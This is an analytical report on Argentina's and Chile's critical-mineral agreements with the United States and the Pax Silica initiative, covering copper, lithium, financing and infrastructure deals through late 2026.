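The Chilean concentrate that went to China in 2025 contained 2.56 million tonnes of copper, far more than Japan's entire smelter output. Chile could process some of it. Its smelters run at only about 60 percent of capacity, and if they reached 90 percent, like the best quarter of the world's smelters, they could take another 430,000 tonnes of copper, a sixth of what goes to China. Vera reports that Enami also plans to rebuild its Paipote smelter for $1.7 billion and expects to decide in January. Enami is still negotiating with mining companies for concentrate, and the furnace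 it has chosen is a Chinese design.

New smelters could make a bigger difference, but slowly. Monsalve Helfant and colleagues count projects worldwide that would add 8.2 million tonnes of capacity by 2041. India has 24 percent of it, Kazakhstan 5 percent, and the United States and Australia 3 percent each. Together, these Pax Silica members would add 2.9 million tonnes, compared with about 2 million in China. In principle, that would be enough to smelt all the Chilean copper that China now smelts. But new smelters wouldn't increase the supply of concentrate, which is so scarce that they would have to outbid Chinese smelters that can accept almost no fee for processing it.

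Copper still passes the third test of complementarity if the aim is only to supply AI. Pax Silica members already receive about 2.3 million tonnes of Chilean copper a year as concentrate and refined metal, more than five times what BloombergNEF expects all the world's data centers to use. But copper fails the test, at least until the late 2030s, if the aim is to move Chile's copper trade as a whole away from China.

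Lithium can reach the makers of some batteries without passing through China. Japan and South Korea make nickel-based cathodes and cells, mostly for electric cars, and a plant at Naraha in Japan was built to turn lithium carbonate from Olaroz in Argentina into lithium hydroxide for these batteries. Data center storage mostly uses lithium iron phosphate batteries. South Korean companies have started making these in the United States, but they have relied largely on Chinese suppliers for the cathode powder. Until the partners have enough cathode plants of their own, Chilean and Argentine lithium will mostly reach their data centers through China.

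## What had each country already agreed with Washington?

Argentina signed two texts on minerals with the United States before it joined Pax Silica: a framework on 4 February 2026 and a trade agreement the next day. Chile signed a declaration on 12 March that set up consultations, and a memorandum of understanding on 20 April. Only the trade agreement is clearly binding, and Argentina still had to complete its domestic procedures before the agreement could take effect. As far as is publicly known, none of the four texts requires either country to deliver a particular amount of any mineral.

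### Argentina's minerals framework

Argentina signed the framework in Washington at a critical minerals meeting convened by Secretary of State Marco Rubio, according to Reuters' *Argentina y EEUU firman acuerdo sobre minerales críticos*. The United States signed eleven frameworks or memoranda that day, had signed ten in the previous five months and had completed negotiations on seventeen more, according to a State Department fact sheet cited in *The Trump Administration's Many Tools for Seizing Critical Minerals Abroad* (Nguyen, 2026), a critical inventory for the advocacy group Public Citizen.

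Milei's government had signed an earlier minerals memorandum with the Biden administration in August 2024 to publicize investment opportunities and find projects the two countries could finance together, according to the Argentine Foreign Ministry's *Argentina and United States signed memorandum cooperation critical minerals*.

The US government had not published the 2026 framework by August, according to Nguyen. In her draft resolution in Argentina's Chamber of Deputies, the opposition deputy María Teresa García links to an entry in the foreign ministry's treaty database but still asks the government for a complete copy. She also quotes several passages of the framework from EconoJournal, an Argentine energy news site. They closely resemble a blank US template, with "[Country X]" in place of the partner's name, that appeared on a Lithuanian government website under the title *Framework between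 the Government of the United States of America*. The titles are nearly identical too, so the template is probably a good guide to the rest of Argentina's text, though Argentina and the US may have changed or dropped some clauses.

| Subject | US template | What is known of Argentina's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Closer cooperation to speed up secure supply, using US industrial demand and stockpiles | A general commitment to secure, resilient and competitive supply |
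| Investment in mining and processing | Loans, guarantees, equity, insurance and help with offtake agreements, with "significant amounts" of finance within six months | Grants, guarantees, loans and equity |
| Prices | Preferential trade among those who meet high standards, protected by price floors or similar measures | High-standard markets with reference prices |
| Permits | Faster and simpler procedures | Some kind of simplification, probably of permits |
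| Third countries | Stronger tools to review and deter sales of mineral assets on national security grounds | Protection against non-market policies and unfair trade |
| Early notice | Advance notice of mineral assets that may be for sale in the partner country or by its companies | Argentina tells the United States as soon as possible about future tenders and projects of interest |

The last row may explain why some reports said that Washington had gained privileged access. Latin America Reports' *Behind the U.S. and Argentina's $130 billion critical minerals deal* (2026), for example, says that the United States "secured priority access" to Argentine minerals. Early notice is weaker than priority access. If the owner of a lithium project in Salta wanted to sell, US officials would hear about it early and could look for an American buyer, but the owner could still accept a higher offer from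 a Chinese company. A right of first refusal would let the American buyer match that offer and get the project.

A stronger clause is possible, though. Nguyen found that the 2025 US memorandum with Thailand includes an expectation of a "first opportunity to invest", but those with Malaysia and the United Kingdom do not. SAFE, a US energy security group, expects the February texts to resemble the 2025 ones, according to its comparison, *Summary of Bilateral Critical Minerals Deals* (2026). Other members of Argentina's Chamber of Deputies have asked whether a minerals memorandum with the United States guarantees preference to American companies.

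The $130 billion figure is even harder to believe, and nothing known about the framework accounts for it. It equals about 21 years of Argentina's total mineral exports at the 2025 level and is more than twice the mining investment that companies had proposed under RIGI by June.

García reports that Foreign Minister Quirno signed the framework for Argentina. It is very likely non-binding, since the template explicitly is. The template also makes everything subject to available funds and lets either side leave with 30 days' notice. If Argentina's version includes the template's six-month target for finance, the deadline was 4 August 2026.

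### The trade agreement signed a day later

US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Quirno signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade and Investment on 5 February, according to USTR's *Ambassador Greer Signs the United States–Argentina Agreement on Reciprocal Trade and Investment* (2026). It built on a November 2025 trade framework that already prioritized critical minerals, as the Atlantic Council notes. Much of the agreement covers cars, medicines, meat and cheese names.

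Article 5.1 is the most important minerals clause in the main text, which is available in the World Trade Institute's *Argentina* (2026). It requires Argentina to "allow and facilitate" American investment in exploring for, mining, refining, processing, transporting and exporting critical minerals, on terms no worse than those for its own investors in similar circumstances. An American company could object if a new rule favored an Argentine competitor, but the article gives the company no claim to minerals that the competitor mines and sells to China. The article doesn't mention the provinces, although they grant the concessions and most of the permits.

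In return, the United States promises "to consider supporting" finance for critical sectors in Argentina through EXIM and the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), which invests in developing countries. It could consider a loan, reject it and still meet this obligation. SAFE's comparison found no named projects and no investment commitment for Argentina, while the October 2025 framework with Australia came with eight projects and at least $3 billion in finance.

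The clauses about third countries go further:

- If the United States adopts a tariff or other trade measure for its economic or national security, Argentina must adopt one with a similar effect "when appropriate".
- Argentina must act against unfair trade practices by foreign-controlled companies on its territory and share information about them with Washington.
- It must cooperate on investment security, including by exploring a mechanism to screen foreign investments for security risks.
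- If the agreement's benefits go substantially to third countries or their nationals, either side may introduce rules of origin to prevent it.

None of these clauses names China or forces Ganfeng or Zijin to sell its lithium plants. But a screening mechanism could make it harder for Chinese companies to buy more plants. In theory, the United States could also use rules of origin to deny tariff benefits to lithium from Chinese-owned plants. That would make little difference for now, since China is their main market.

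An annex to the agreement contains a separate article on critical minerals. According to El Cronista's *El Gobierno busca acelerar las inversiones de EEUU*, the article includes a fast track for investments. A source close to the negotiations told the newspaper that the Americans needed this because RIGI, which offers quick procedures, was going to end. The government has since extended the RIGI application window to July 2027, so the fast track will matter most for projects that apply after that. The annex probably also covers minerals pricing, since SAFE found language on pricing in the agreement and the main articles have none.

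Another clause in the annex, which could be useful sooner, requires Argentina to exempt more used capital goods, including mining equipment, from its import ban. Used trucks and drills cost much less than new ones, which could help smaller mining companies in particular.

### Is the trade agreement in force?

The agreement takes effect 60 days after the two governments notify each other that they have completed their legal procedures. Argentina had not yet done so when the trade publication Panorama Minero published *U.S. Deploys Financing Tools for Argentina's Critical Minerals*. Once in force, the agreement binds both sides, but either can end it with six months' notice. It sets up no tribunal. A government that thinks the other has broken the agreement should first seek consultations when practicable, and can then act under its own law, for example by raising tariffs.

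In return, Argentina was to get mainly a lower US "reciprocal" tariff. President Trump had imposed these tariffs under an emergency powers law, and the Supreme Court struck them down on 20 February, two weeks after the signing. Nguyen reports that Malaysia then declared its own agreement "null and void". Argentina now has less to gain from ratifying, although Washington can still impose tariffs on national security grounds, and good relations might help Argentina avoid those.

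### Chile's Joint Declaration of 12 March

Chile was not at the February meeting, according to Nguyen's list of participants. President Gabriel Boric was still in office, and relations with Washington were poor. On 20 February, after the meeting, the United States revoked the visas of three senior Chilean officials. The Rio Times' *Chile Joins US Minerals Push With New Signed Agreements* links this to a lithium tender won by "Mobile China", a Chinese state company. This must be China Mobile, a telecommunications company, and the dispute was almost certainly about a planned undersea cable to Hong Kong.

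José Antonio Kast took office on 11 March. The next day, US Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau and Chile's foreign minister, Francisco Pérez Mackenna, signed a joint declaration at a ceremony that Kast oversaw, Reuters reported in *Chile, US eye collaboration on rare earths and other critical minerals*. Its full title is "Joint Declaration for the Establishment of Consultations on Critical Minerals and Rare Earth Elements". DLA Piper lists four main topics for the consultations:

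1. Mechanisms to strengthen supply chains for critical minerals and rare earths.
2. Projects of interest that the two countries could identify together to fill gaps in those supply chains.
3. The management of mineral scrap, to make supply more diverse.
4. Ways to finance projects.

All four are also in the US template, some almost word for word. For instance, the template's participants "intend to jointly identify projects of interest", and they plan to work together on managing scrap for the same reason. So American officials probably brought to Santiago the list of ideas they had used for the February frameworks, and Chile agreed to discuss part of it.

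The four topics leave out price floors, faster permits, restrictions on asset sales and early notice of investment opportunities, the parts of the template that would most affect how Chile runs its mining industry. The list may be incomplete, because DLA Piper says only that the four were among the topics. But a government on its second day in office had good reason to start with the easier subjects.

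The scrap workstream is probably the least important for AI in the next few years. Data centers built in the 2020s won't produce much copper scrap for a long time, and Chile has far more copper in its mines than in old equipment. The template pairs scrap with investment in recycling technology, which is more useful to the United States because it produces a lot of scrap.

Finance is more likely to lead to mineral supply. DLA Piper notes that the Trump administration has instructed EXIM and the DFC to finance mining projects abroad that export their minerals to the United States. A Chilean company that wanted such a loan might have to promise some of its output to American buyers, even though the declaration doesn't require it. EXIM issued letters of interest, which are not loans, for $14.1 billion in 2025.

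The first consultation was due within 15 days, by 27 March, with the aim of reaching a more detailed agreement. The declaration sets no date for that agreement.

### What did Chile sign on 20 April?

Chile and the United States signed two documents in Santiago on 20 April. UPI's *Chile, U.S. sign deals on critical minerals, security* (2026) describes the one on minerals as a memorandum of understanding to expand cooperation from exploration to processing. The other amended an existing agreement on drug control and policing. Washington promised $1 million that day for the policing amendment, to pay for training, equipment and technical help against organized crime.

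The memorandum seems to reflect Chile's wishes more than the March declaration did. Pérez Mackenna said the memorandum should help the country attract investment and move toward "greater value generation", meaning Chile would do more than export raw materials. LatinNews' *New Chilean government eyes value added* reports that he also saw it as an opportunity for technology transfer and for training Chilean workers. These are aims, and neither account mentions a refinery or factory that the United States agreed to help build.

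The April agreements are probably not binding on minerals, although The Rio Times calls them "binding instruments". A memorandum of understanding usually records what governments intend to do without creating legal obligations, and Nguyen found that the minerals memoranda are generally non-binding.

Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control and international security, led the American delegation. Photo captions carried by BTA (2026), the Bulgarian news agency, show that he signed the security agreement with Chile's security minister, Trinidad Steinert, which is a normal job for an official with his title. The Rio Times also infers from his signature that Washington treats Chilean copper, lithium and rare earths as national security inputs. Washington may well see them that way, but his signing a security agreement is little evidence of it. It is unclear who signed the minerals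 memorandum. The most likely candidates are Pérez Mackenna and the US ambassador, Brandon Judd, who both spoke about it at the ceremony.

Chile's government did not release the text at the signing. In August, Nguyen still listed the Chilean agreement as announced by Chile or the press but not by Washington, with no text available. In early October, Chile's Chamber of Deputies asked the government to protect national sovereignty in its critical minerals negotiations with the United States, according to *Piden al gobierno chileno proteger la soberanía en trato con EEUU* (Esquivel Sarría, 2026). The request suggests that the two countries either had not finished the more detailed agreement they planned in March or were already working on another one.

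### How different were the two countries' positions?

By June, Argentina had gone further than Chile, but the difference was smaller than "a framework" and "consultations" make it sound.

| | Argentina: framework, 4 February | Argentina: trade agreement, 5 February | Chile: Joint Declaration, 12 March | Chile: memorandum, 20 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Quirno for Argentina, US signatory unclear | Greer and Quirno | Landau and Pérez Mackenna | Unclear |
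| Legal force | Very likely non-binding | Binding once in force | Commitment to hold consultations | Very likely non-binding |
| Preferred access | Early notice of tenders and projects | Equal treatment with Argentine investors in the main text | None in the four workstreams | Unknown |
| Quantity | None known | None in the main text | None in the four workstreams | None known |
| Deadline | Possibly six months for finance | None for minerals in the main text | First consultation within 15 days | None known |
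| Text public by August | Not released by the US | Yes | Described in detail by DLA Piper | No |

For a few weeks in March and April, Argentina had specific promises on prices, finance and early notice, while Chile had a list of topics. With the April memorandum, Chile caught up at least in form and perhaps in substance, though this is hard to judge without either text.

The clearest remaining difference is that Chile has signed no trade deal with the Trump administration comparable to Argentina's. It may not have needed one for mining, because a free trade agreement in force since 2004 already gives American investors in Chile equal treatment and access to international arbitration. American companies also mine copper and lithium there on a large scale. Argentina was trying to attract an industry that Chile already has, so it had more reason to make promises to investors.

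Nguyen also argues that these deals differ because countries that depended more on US tariff relief, security or military support gave up more control over their minerals. The United Kingdom signed a two-page memorandum with no binding obligations, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which was fighting a rebellion, gave American companies a right of first offer on certain deposits. Argentina partly fits this pattern because it received a currency swap line from the US Treasury in October 2025, a few months before it signed. But Milei had wanted closer ties with Washington and more foreign mining investment anyway, so attributing the terms to pressure alone would be too simple.

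### Do Project Vault and FORGE cover their minerals?

Project Vault is a US reserve of critical minerals that the Trump administration launched in February 2026. EXIM agreed to lend it up to $10 billion, and private investors planned to add about $1.7 billion. It is meant to store materials American manufacturers need so they can keep working if a supplier cuts them off.

If the reserve follows the official US list of critical minerals, copper, lithium, rhenium, silver and boron would be eligible, but molybdenum would not. The reserve might still buy none of them, or buy them from other countries. Neither Argentina nor Chile has a known agreement to supply it.

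The case for storing Chilean copper is weak. Project Vault's budget would buy less than a quarter of what Chile mined in 2025, at that year's prices, and traders have already built up stocks of more than 1 million tonnes in the United States. Storing rhenium makes more sense, because the United States imports most of what it uses and buying all of Chile's 2025 output would take less than 1 percent of the budget.

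US defense contractors might also become customers. In July 2026, Trump ordered stricter enforcement of rules against buying sensitive materials from adversaries. The order still lets contractors buy minerals from foreign projects that EXIM or the DFC has financed, according to Nguyen's summary. An Argentine or Chilean mine with a loan from either agency would have an advantage with these buyers.

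FORGE, the Forum on Resource Geostrategic Engagement, is a group of governments that aims for preferential trade in critical minerals, with coordinated price floors. Washington announced it at the February meeting as the successor to the Biden administration's Minerals Security Partnership. Nguyen could not find a complete list of members. The 17 known members all come from the earlier partnership and do not include Argentina or Chile. Argentina is a more obvious candidate than Chile because it attended the meeting.

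For the two countries, a price floor would matter most for lithium. Copper is already so expensive that a floor would probably have no effect. But a guaranteed lithium price of, say, $12 a kilogram would have helped Argentine producers in 2025, when they received well below that, and would cost buyers nothing extra in 2026 if CAEM's price forecast is right. A floor would also make it easier for a company to borrow for a new plant, because the bank would know the lowest price the company could receive.

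No such price floor exists yet for Argentine or Chilean lithium. The US Trade Representative wants to negotiate a binding agreement among several countries that would use tariffs or similar border measures to keep cheap imports from undercutting the floor. Mexico, Japan and the European Union have signed action plans to prepare for it, but Argentina and Chile have not. The reference prices in Argentina's framework are at most a first step toward a price floor.

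### What did the June signature add?

Joining Pax Silica added little to what Argentina had already agreed with Washington on minerals. Argentina's February texts were more specific than the Pax Silica Declaration on finance, prices and investment screening, and the trade agreement was designed to be binding. The main addition was the other members, since Argentina's February promises were to the United States alone. Pax Silica also includes Japan and South Korea, which buy lithium and make batteries, and several countries with copper smelters.

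The Declaration probably added more new subjects for Chile than for Argentina. It covers coordination against dumping and cooperation on investment security, neither of which was among the four workstreams in March. Unless the April memorandum already covered them, June was the first time Kast's government endorsed them in a text with Washington. Investment security is the more sensitive subject for Chile because China buys so many of its minerals, though the Declaration does not require Chile to block any investment.

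According to Nguyen, the $250 million Pax Silica Fund is open to the initiative's signatories, so both countries can also seek money from it. The fund equals 1.4 percent of what Vicuña alone would cost, so it could pay for studies or a small processing plant but not for a large copper mine.

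## What supply commitments followed the accession?

No government is known to have promised a specific tonnage of any mineral since Argentina and Chile joined Pax Silica in June 2026. In the following months, the two countries signed several statements of intent, lenders financed Argentine lithium plants, and the United States offered Argentina up to $7 billion in export finance, most of it for natural gas. None of these is known to include a contract to deliver minerals to another Pax Silica member, or to have any link to the initiative beyond its timing.

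| Date in 2026 | Event | Type | What is firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early July | Argentina and Chile relaunch their 1997 mining treaty | Statement of intent | Only the treaty itself, which is decades old |
| August | The Cauchari-Olaroz lithium venture borrows $220 million | Loan | The whole amount |
| 28 August | A development bank announces up to $700 million for Posco's lithium plants | Loan | Up to $250 million from the bank itself |
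| 28 August | Argentina, Bolivia, Chile and Peru sign a minerals declaration | Statement of intent | No supply |
| 3 September | US-Argentina Critical Minerals Forum | Statement of intent | No supply |
| September | "Shield of the Americas" declaration | Statement of intent | No supply |
| 23 September | Andes-Atlantic Corridor | Loan offer and infrastructure plans | No known US loan |
| 29 October | Rio Tinto opens two lithium projects | Completed projects | 25,000 tonnes a year of capacity |

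The $1.175 billion loan for a lithium project in Salta is not in the table because the lenders signed it in March, before Argentina joined.

### The 1997 mining treaty

Some of the largest undeveloped copper deposits in the Andes are on or near the Argentina-Chile border. In 1997 the two governments signed the Mining Integration and Complementation Treaty so that companies could work on both sides. They relaunched it in Buenos Aires in early July, according to Marchetti's *Chile y Argentina reactivan tratado minero binacional* (2026).

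Normally, a mining company can't treat two sides of an international border as one site. Workers and trucks have to use an official crossing, which may be hours away, and border-zone laws can limit what foreigners may own. For a particular project, the treaty lets the governments sign a protocol that marks out an area in both countries where people and equipment can move under simplified controls. But Cristian Vasseur, the Chilean mining ministry's representative in Valparaíso, says in Macellari's *El escenario que abre para la minería sostenible el acuerdo* (2026) that the treaty does not change environmental, labor, tax or mining law in either country.

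Vicuña, the copper project of BHP and Lundin Mining, is the best example. One of its two deposits, Filo del Sol, extends across the border, with most of it in Argentina. A mine there could work like this:

1. **Ore:** The company digs one pit across the border. The province of San Juan collects royalties on the ore from the Argentine side, and Chile taxes the ore from its own.
2. **Water:** A desalination plant on the Pacific coast supplies the mine. The pipeline needs Chilean permits because it has to cross Chile.
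3. **Workers and equipment:** Chilean contractors enter through a checkpoint at the edge of the project area instead of a regular border post.
4. **Exports:** At 400,000 tonnes of copper a year, the mine ships about 1.5 million tonnes of concentrate. That is some 135 truckloads a day if each truck carries 30 tonnes. The Pacific is less than 200 kilometers away in a straight line, while an Atlantic port could be more than 1,000 kilometers away by land.

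Vicuña intends to use desalinated water from the Pacific but has not specified whether it would rely on Chilean infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Argentina, Chile revive cross-border mining framework for investment* (2026). BHP has not said whether the company will use existing infrastructure. Plans for Los Azules, also near the border, include neither desalinated water nor exports through Chile, though a spokesperson told Reuters that the company was interested in the talks.

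The treaty can do little if one country objects, as Barrick's Pascua-Lama gold and silver project showed. That deposit also straddles the border, and the governments signed a protocol for it in 2004. Barrick spent billions of dollars and stopped construction in 2013, and in 2020 a Chilean environmental court ordered the Chilean side to close permanently. Vicuña would face similar environmental questions. Yahaira Barrueto, a mining engineer at Chile's Federico Santa María University, says in Macellari's article that projects this high in the mountains are often among glaciers and river sources.

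Chile's mining minister, Daniel Mas, said in August that the treaty could help unlock more than $20.7 billion of investment and add 540,000 tonnes to annual copper production. That would more than replace the 450,000 tonnes that Chile is expected to lose in 2026, but much of the new copper would come from Argentina. The figure is his estimate of what companies might build, not a promise by either government, and his deputy told Reuters that there was no fixed timeline.

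It is unclear which projects Mas was counting. Vicuña and Los Azules would together cost $21 billion and produce about 550,000 tonnes a year, close to both of his figures. Adding El Pachón, the third project Reuters lists as a likely beneficiary, would raise the cost above $30 billion. If Mas meant Vicuña and Los Azules, the companies had planned almost all of the investment before the relaunch, and the treaty would mainly make it cheaper or faster.

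Reuters attributes the revival to Kast's and Milei's wish to attract private investment and does not mention Pax Silica. However, Fabián Gregorio, who runs the San Jorge copper project in the Argentine province of Mendoza, used a word much like Helberg's when he spoke of the "complementariedad" between Argentina's geology and Chile's experience. This complementarity is between the two new members, with Chile supplying ports, engineers and equipment rather than more copper. Joaquín Villarino of the Consejo Minero likewise spoke of "enormous opportunities for Chilean suppliers".

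### Two lithium loans in August

The first new financing after the accession went to Cauchari-Olaroz, a lithium venture with a Chinese partner, Ganfeng. The venture closed $220 million of debt to fund a second stage of production, according to *Cauchari-Olaroz Lands US$220 Million to Fund Its Lithium Expansion* (Caldero, 2026). Ganfeng can buy well over half of the plant's current output. If it gets similar rights to the second stage, the loan will increase supply to Ganfeng more than to Pax Silica members.

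The other loan much more plausibly supports Pax Silica's aims, although it isn't part of the initiative. On 28 August, IDB Invest, the private-sector arm of the Inter-American Development Bank, announced financing for the South Korean company Posco (Reuters, *IDB Invest to back Posco Argentina lithium expansion with up to $700m*, 2026). IDB Invest will lend up to $250 million itself and try to raise up to $450 million from other institutions. The money is for the period when Posco starts up its two plants at Sal de Oro, one for lithium hydroxide and one for lithium carbonate, and gradually increases production.

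IDB Invest expects Sal de Oro to export about 48,000 tonnes of lithium products a year once it is fully operational. This is consistent with 25,000 tonnes of hydroxide from the first plant and 23,000 tonnes of carbonate from the new one. The first plant could already make that much hydroxide in 2025, equal to 22,000 tonnes of lithium carbonate equivalent. The lithium plant that opened in northern Argentina in October also has a capacity of 23,000 tonnes, so it is probably Posco's.

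Posco also makes battery materials, so much of this lithium could go to factories in South Korea, a founding member of Pax Silica. Posco owns the plants, so it would not need a government agreement to do this. But IDB Invest does not name any buyers or require Posco to sell to particular countries. It presents the loan as part of its own program for Latin American minerals, IDB LAC Minerals.

### The $1.175 billion loan in Salta

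The Salta loan is for Rincón, a lithium project owned by Rio Tinto. The Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC, 2026) dates the loan agreement to 10 March, more than three months before Argentina joined Pax Silica. The loan returned to the news in August because William Husband, Citi's global head of metals and mining, highlighted it in a La Nación interview, *Litio abundante, cobre escaso* (Diamante, 2026). Readers could easily have mistaken it for a result of the accession.

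IDB Invest gives the amounts:

| Lender | Maximum amount |
|---|---|
| International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank Group | $400 million |
| Export Finance Australia | $275 million |
| JBIC | $240 million |
| Commercial banks, with cover from JBIC | $160 million |
| IDB Invest | $100 million |

The commercial lenders include Mizuho and the Tokyo branch of Citibank, which is also the agent bank. The US government is a shareholder in the International Finance Corporation and IDB Invest, but it is not a direct lender.

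The Japanese and Australian state lenders account for $515 million, or 44 percent of the total. Both countries had signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025, so members were financing Argentine lithium before Argentina joined. They might well have done so without Pax Silica, since loans of this size usually take many months to prepare.

Rincón will cost $2.5 billion and should eventually produce about 60,000 tonnes of battery-grade lithium carbonate a year, according to Rio Tinto. That is about half of what Argentina produced in 2025, and enough to make batteries that could power 25 gigawatts of data centers for four hours. The mine could operate for more than 40 years and has begun exporting, according to Panorama Minero's *Rio Tinto Secures US$1.175 Billion for Argentina Lithium Project*.

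Neither Rio Tinto nor the lenders named the buyers when they announced the loan. Rio Tinto's lithium customers include Tesla, which it gained by acquiring the American lithium company Arcadium in 2025, according to Reuters' *Rio Tinto sees lithium as fastest-growing division, executive says* (2026). Tesla makes the Megapack batteries that some AI data centers use, so Argentine lithium could plausibly reach those centers through Tesla. But Rio Tinto also sells lithium in China, and the announced terms don't prevent it from selling Rincón's lithium there. JBIC often lends to help Japan secure raw materials, so a Japanese buyer is possible too.

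### The four-country declaration of 28 August

Argentina, Bolivia, Chile and Peru signed a joint declaration on strategic minerals in Santiago on the day IDB Invest announced the Posco loan. Mas signed for Chile and Luis Lucero, the mining secretary, for Argentina, according to CNN Chile's *Chile suscribe acuerdo minero regional* (2026). The signers want the region to become a reliable supplier of the minerals needed for clean energy, electric vehicles and artificial intelligence.

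The practical part covers cooperation among mining agencies. The governments will explore exchanges on regulation, geology, mining policy and training, seek funding from multilateral organizations, and design joint calls for research and innovation projects, according to LatinNews' *Chile, Argentina, Bolivia, and Peru team up on strategic minerals* (2026). Neither LatinNews nor CNN Chile reports any quantities, prices or buyers.

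Mas said at the signing that the energy transition and AI would require 400 to 600 percent more critical minerals over the next decade. His figures may come from the International Energy Agency's 2021 report on minerals, in whose scenarios clean energy technologies needed four to six times as much mineral supply in 2040 as in 2020. That is an increase of 300 to 500 percent, and the scenarios did not cover AI. For copper, S&P Global expects total demand to rise by only 50 percent between 2025 and 2040.

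Bolivia and Peru have not joined Pax Silica, so the declaration would make little sense as a project of the initiative. The declaration is modeled on the cooperation between Argentina and Chile under the 1997 treaty, which Chile wants to repeat with Bolivia and Peru. Chile has a commercial reason to do so. According to CNN Chile, Mas said that Chile's exports of mining goods and services to the three neighbors were worth six times its mineral exports to them.

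The four governments could also use the declaration to bargain together, since Chile and Peru are two of the world's three largest copper producers. So far they have agreed only to present themselves jointly as a reliable supplier, not to coordinate prices or decide together who gets the minerals.

### The September forum in Buenos Aires

The US-Argentina Critical Minerals Forum met on 3 September to turn the February minerals framework into business opportunities. The notice published with the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Critical Minerals Joint Statement (Spanish)* (2026) lists infrastructure, value chains and financing as the main areas, and gives lithium, copper and uranium as examples of the minerals. It describes the forum as a step under that framework and does not mention Pax Silica.

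Panorama Minero reported what American agencies could offer, but no signed deals:

- **DFC** can provide finance and reduce risks for private investors. It looks at how advanced a project is, whether it has permits, how capable the developer is and how much capital others have committed.
- **EXIM** can finance projects that involve American companies or strategic supply chains.
- **USTDA**, the US Trade and Development Agency, can give grants for feasibility studies, technical assistance and pilot projects.

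A USTDA grant could come years before a mine produces anything. If it paid for metallurgical tests at a copper deposit, for example, the results might persuade a bank to lend for construction, or show that the mine would lose money. The agency has done much less in Argentina than in Brazil so far. Its Latin America manager, Brenda Quiroz Maday, told the forum, "On my scoreboard, we have Brazil six, Argentina one." Brazil is not a member of Pax Silica, so the agency does not choose where to work based on membership.

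Heidi Gómez Rápalo, the chargé d'affaires at the US embassy, again urged Argentina to ratify the trade agreement signed in February. Panorama Minero reports that the agreement includes Argentina's intention to make the United States a priority partner for trade and investment in copper, lithium and other critical minerals, from raw materials to finished products. This is the closest that the known terms of the two countries' agreements come to a preference for American buyers. But it is only an intention, the agreement is not in force, and companies rather than the federal government sell the minerals.

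Argentina's future copper offers more room for new contracts than its lithium does, because companies have yet to settle much of how they will transport, process and sell the copper. A smelter in Japan or a cable manufacturer in the United States could therefore sign an offtake agreement years before the first copper leaves San Juan, and this would be a supply commitment even if it had no connection to Pax Silica.

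### The Andes-Atlantic Corridor

US Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau and Foreign Minister Pablo Quirno announced the Andes-Atlantic corridor in New York on 23 September, on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly. The corridor is meant to link Atlantic ports with Argentina's northwest, which has much of the country's lithium and copper, and with the Vaca Muerta shale fields in Patagonia. Enerdata's *The US and Argentina launch the Andes-Atlantic corridor with USD6bn support* (2026) lists railways, pipelines, ports, power lines and digital networks among the infrastructure the two governments want to build or modernize.

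Washington treats the corridor as part of the Partnership for Global Infrastructure and Investment, a program the G7 launched in 2022. The corridor is the program's first in the Western Hemisphere, according to *Andes Corridor Deepens US-Argentinian Minerals Cooperation* (Edstrom, 2026). Neither this source nor the Associated Press report *US will make up to $7 billion in loans* (Debre, 2026) mentions Pax Silica.

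EXIM said it would make up to $7 billion available through 2027, but up to $6 billion of that is a non-binding offer for a single gas project, as Caldero's *US Offers Argentina Up to US$7 Billion* (2026) points out. If the gas project used the full amount, $1 billion would remain for everything else, or about 3 percent of the combined cost of Vicuña, El Pachón and Los Azules. The headlines gave the impression that much of the $7 billion was for minerals. The Northern Miner's *US, Argentina launch 'Andes-Atlantic Corridor' with up to $7B backing* (2026), for instance, describes it as finance for "critical minerals and energy projects".

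### What is approved, and what is only on offer?

Edstrom names these projects, none of which is a mine or a lithium plant:

| Project | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Argentina LNG, a $51 billion project to liquefy and export gas | Non-binding EXIM term sheet for up to $6 billion, with no final investment decision yet |
| Belgrano, San Martín and Urquiza freight railways | 50-year concessions out to tender |
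| Hidrovía, a river shipping route | 25-year concession awarded to a Belgian-Argentine consortium |
| Power lines for Buenos Aires, about $800 million | Concession launched with a guarantee from the Inter-American Development Bank |
| ARSAT fiber-optic network | $49 million loan from the same bank for the first phase |
| Railways from Vaca Muerta to Bahía Blanca and river ports | Planned |

A term sheet sets out the amount and conditions a lender has in mind. EXIM would still have to examine the gas project before approving a loan, and it could decline. YPF, the Argentine state-controlled oil company leading the project, hoped to make its investment decision before the end of 2026. American companies have already won some of the work, including a pipeline contract worth more than $1 billion for Pumpco.

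The railways matter most for minerals. The Belgrano line reaches Salta and Jujuy, where several of the lithium plants are, and the San Martín line reaches San Juan, where the three big copper projects are. Edstrom says the Urquiza line would also cut costs for lithium and copper mines, but that is probably a mistake, since it runs through the northeast, far from the mines.

Copper companies would gain more from a railway than lithium companies. Argentina's entire lithium output in 2025 would fit on about 11 trucks a day at 30 tonnes each, while Vicuña alone would need 135 a day for its concentrate. Lithium plants also have to bring in large amounts of soda ash and other chemicals, so cheaper freight would still help them.

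The corridor would send minerals to the Atlantic, while the 1997 treaty would make it easier to send them through Chile, so the two partly compete. Each route could serve different mines, but Vicuña is unlikely to need both for its concentrate. If the company builds a road or pipeline to the Pacific, it will have little reason to pay for a long rail journey across Argentina.

### Does the EXIM money tie minerals to American buyers?

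EXIM's money for the infrastructure probably doesn't come with a commitment to supply minerals. EXIM's main job is to help American companies sell abroad. Debre reports that the money would help companies in Argentina borrow to buy American equipment and hire American firms. *Claves para entender la relevancia y qué cambia con el Corredor Andes-Atlántico* (Eleisegui, 2026) also describes it as tied to purchases in the United States.

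If the new operator of the Belgrano railway wanted to buy American locomotives, EXIM could lend it the money or guarantee a bank loan. The operator would repay the lender in dollars over several years and would not owe the United States any lithium. It could carry Ganfeng's lithium to a port for shipment to China as easily as Rio Tinto's lithium for a customer in Japan.

EXIM can tie finance to supply through its January 2025 Supply Chain Resiliency Initiative, under which it can finance a foreign mine that has contracted to sell its output to American companies. The September package covers mining and processing of critical minerals, so an Argentine project might eventually get such a loan. No loan of this kind or offtake contract has been reported under the corridor. According to Debre, the corridor is meant to help exports reach other countries as well as the United States, a much looser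 aim than reserving minerals for American buyers.

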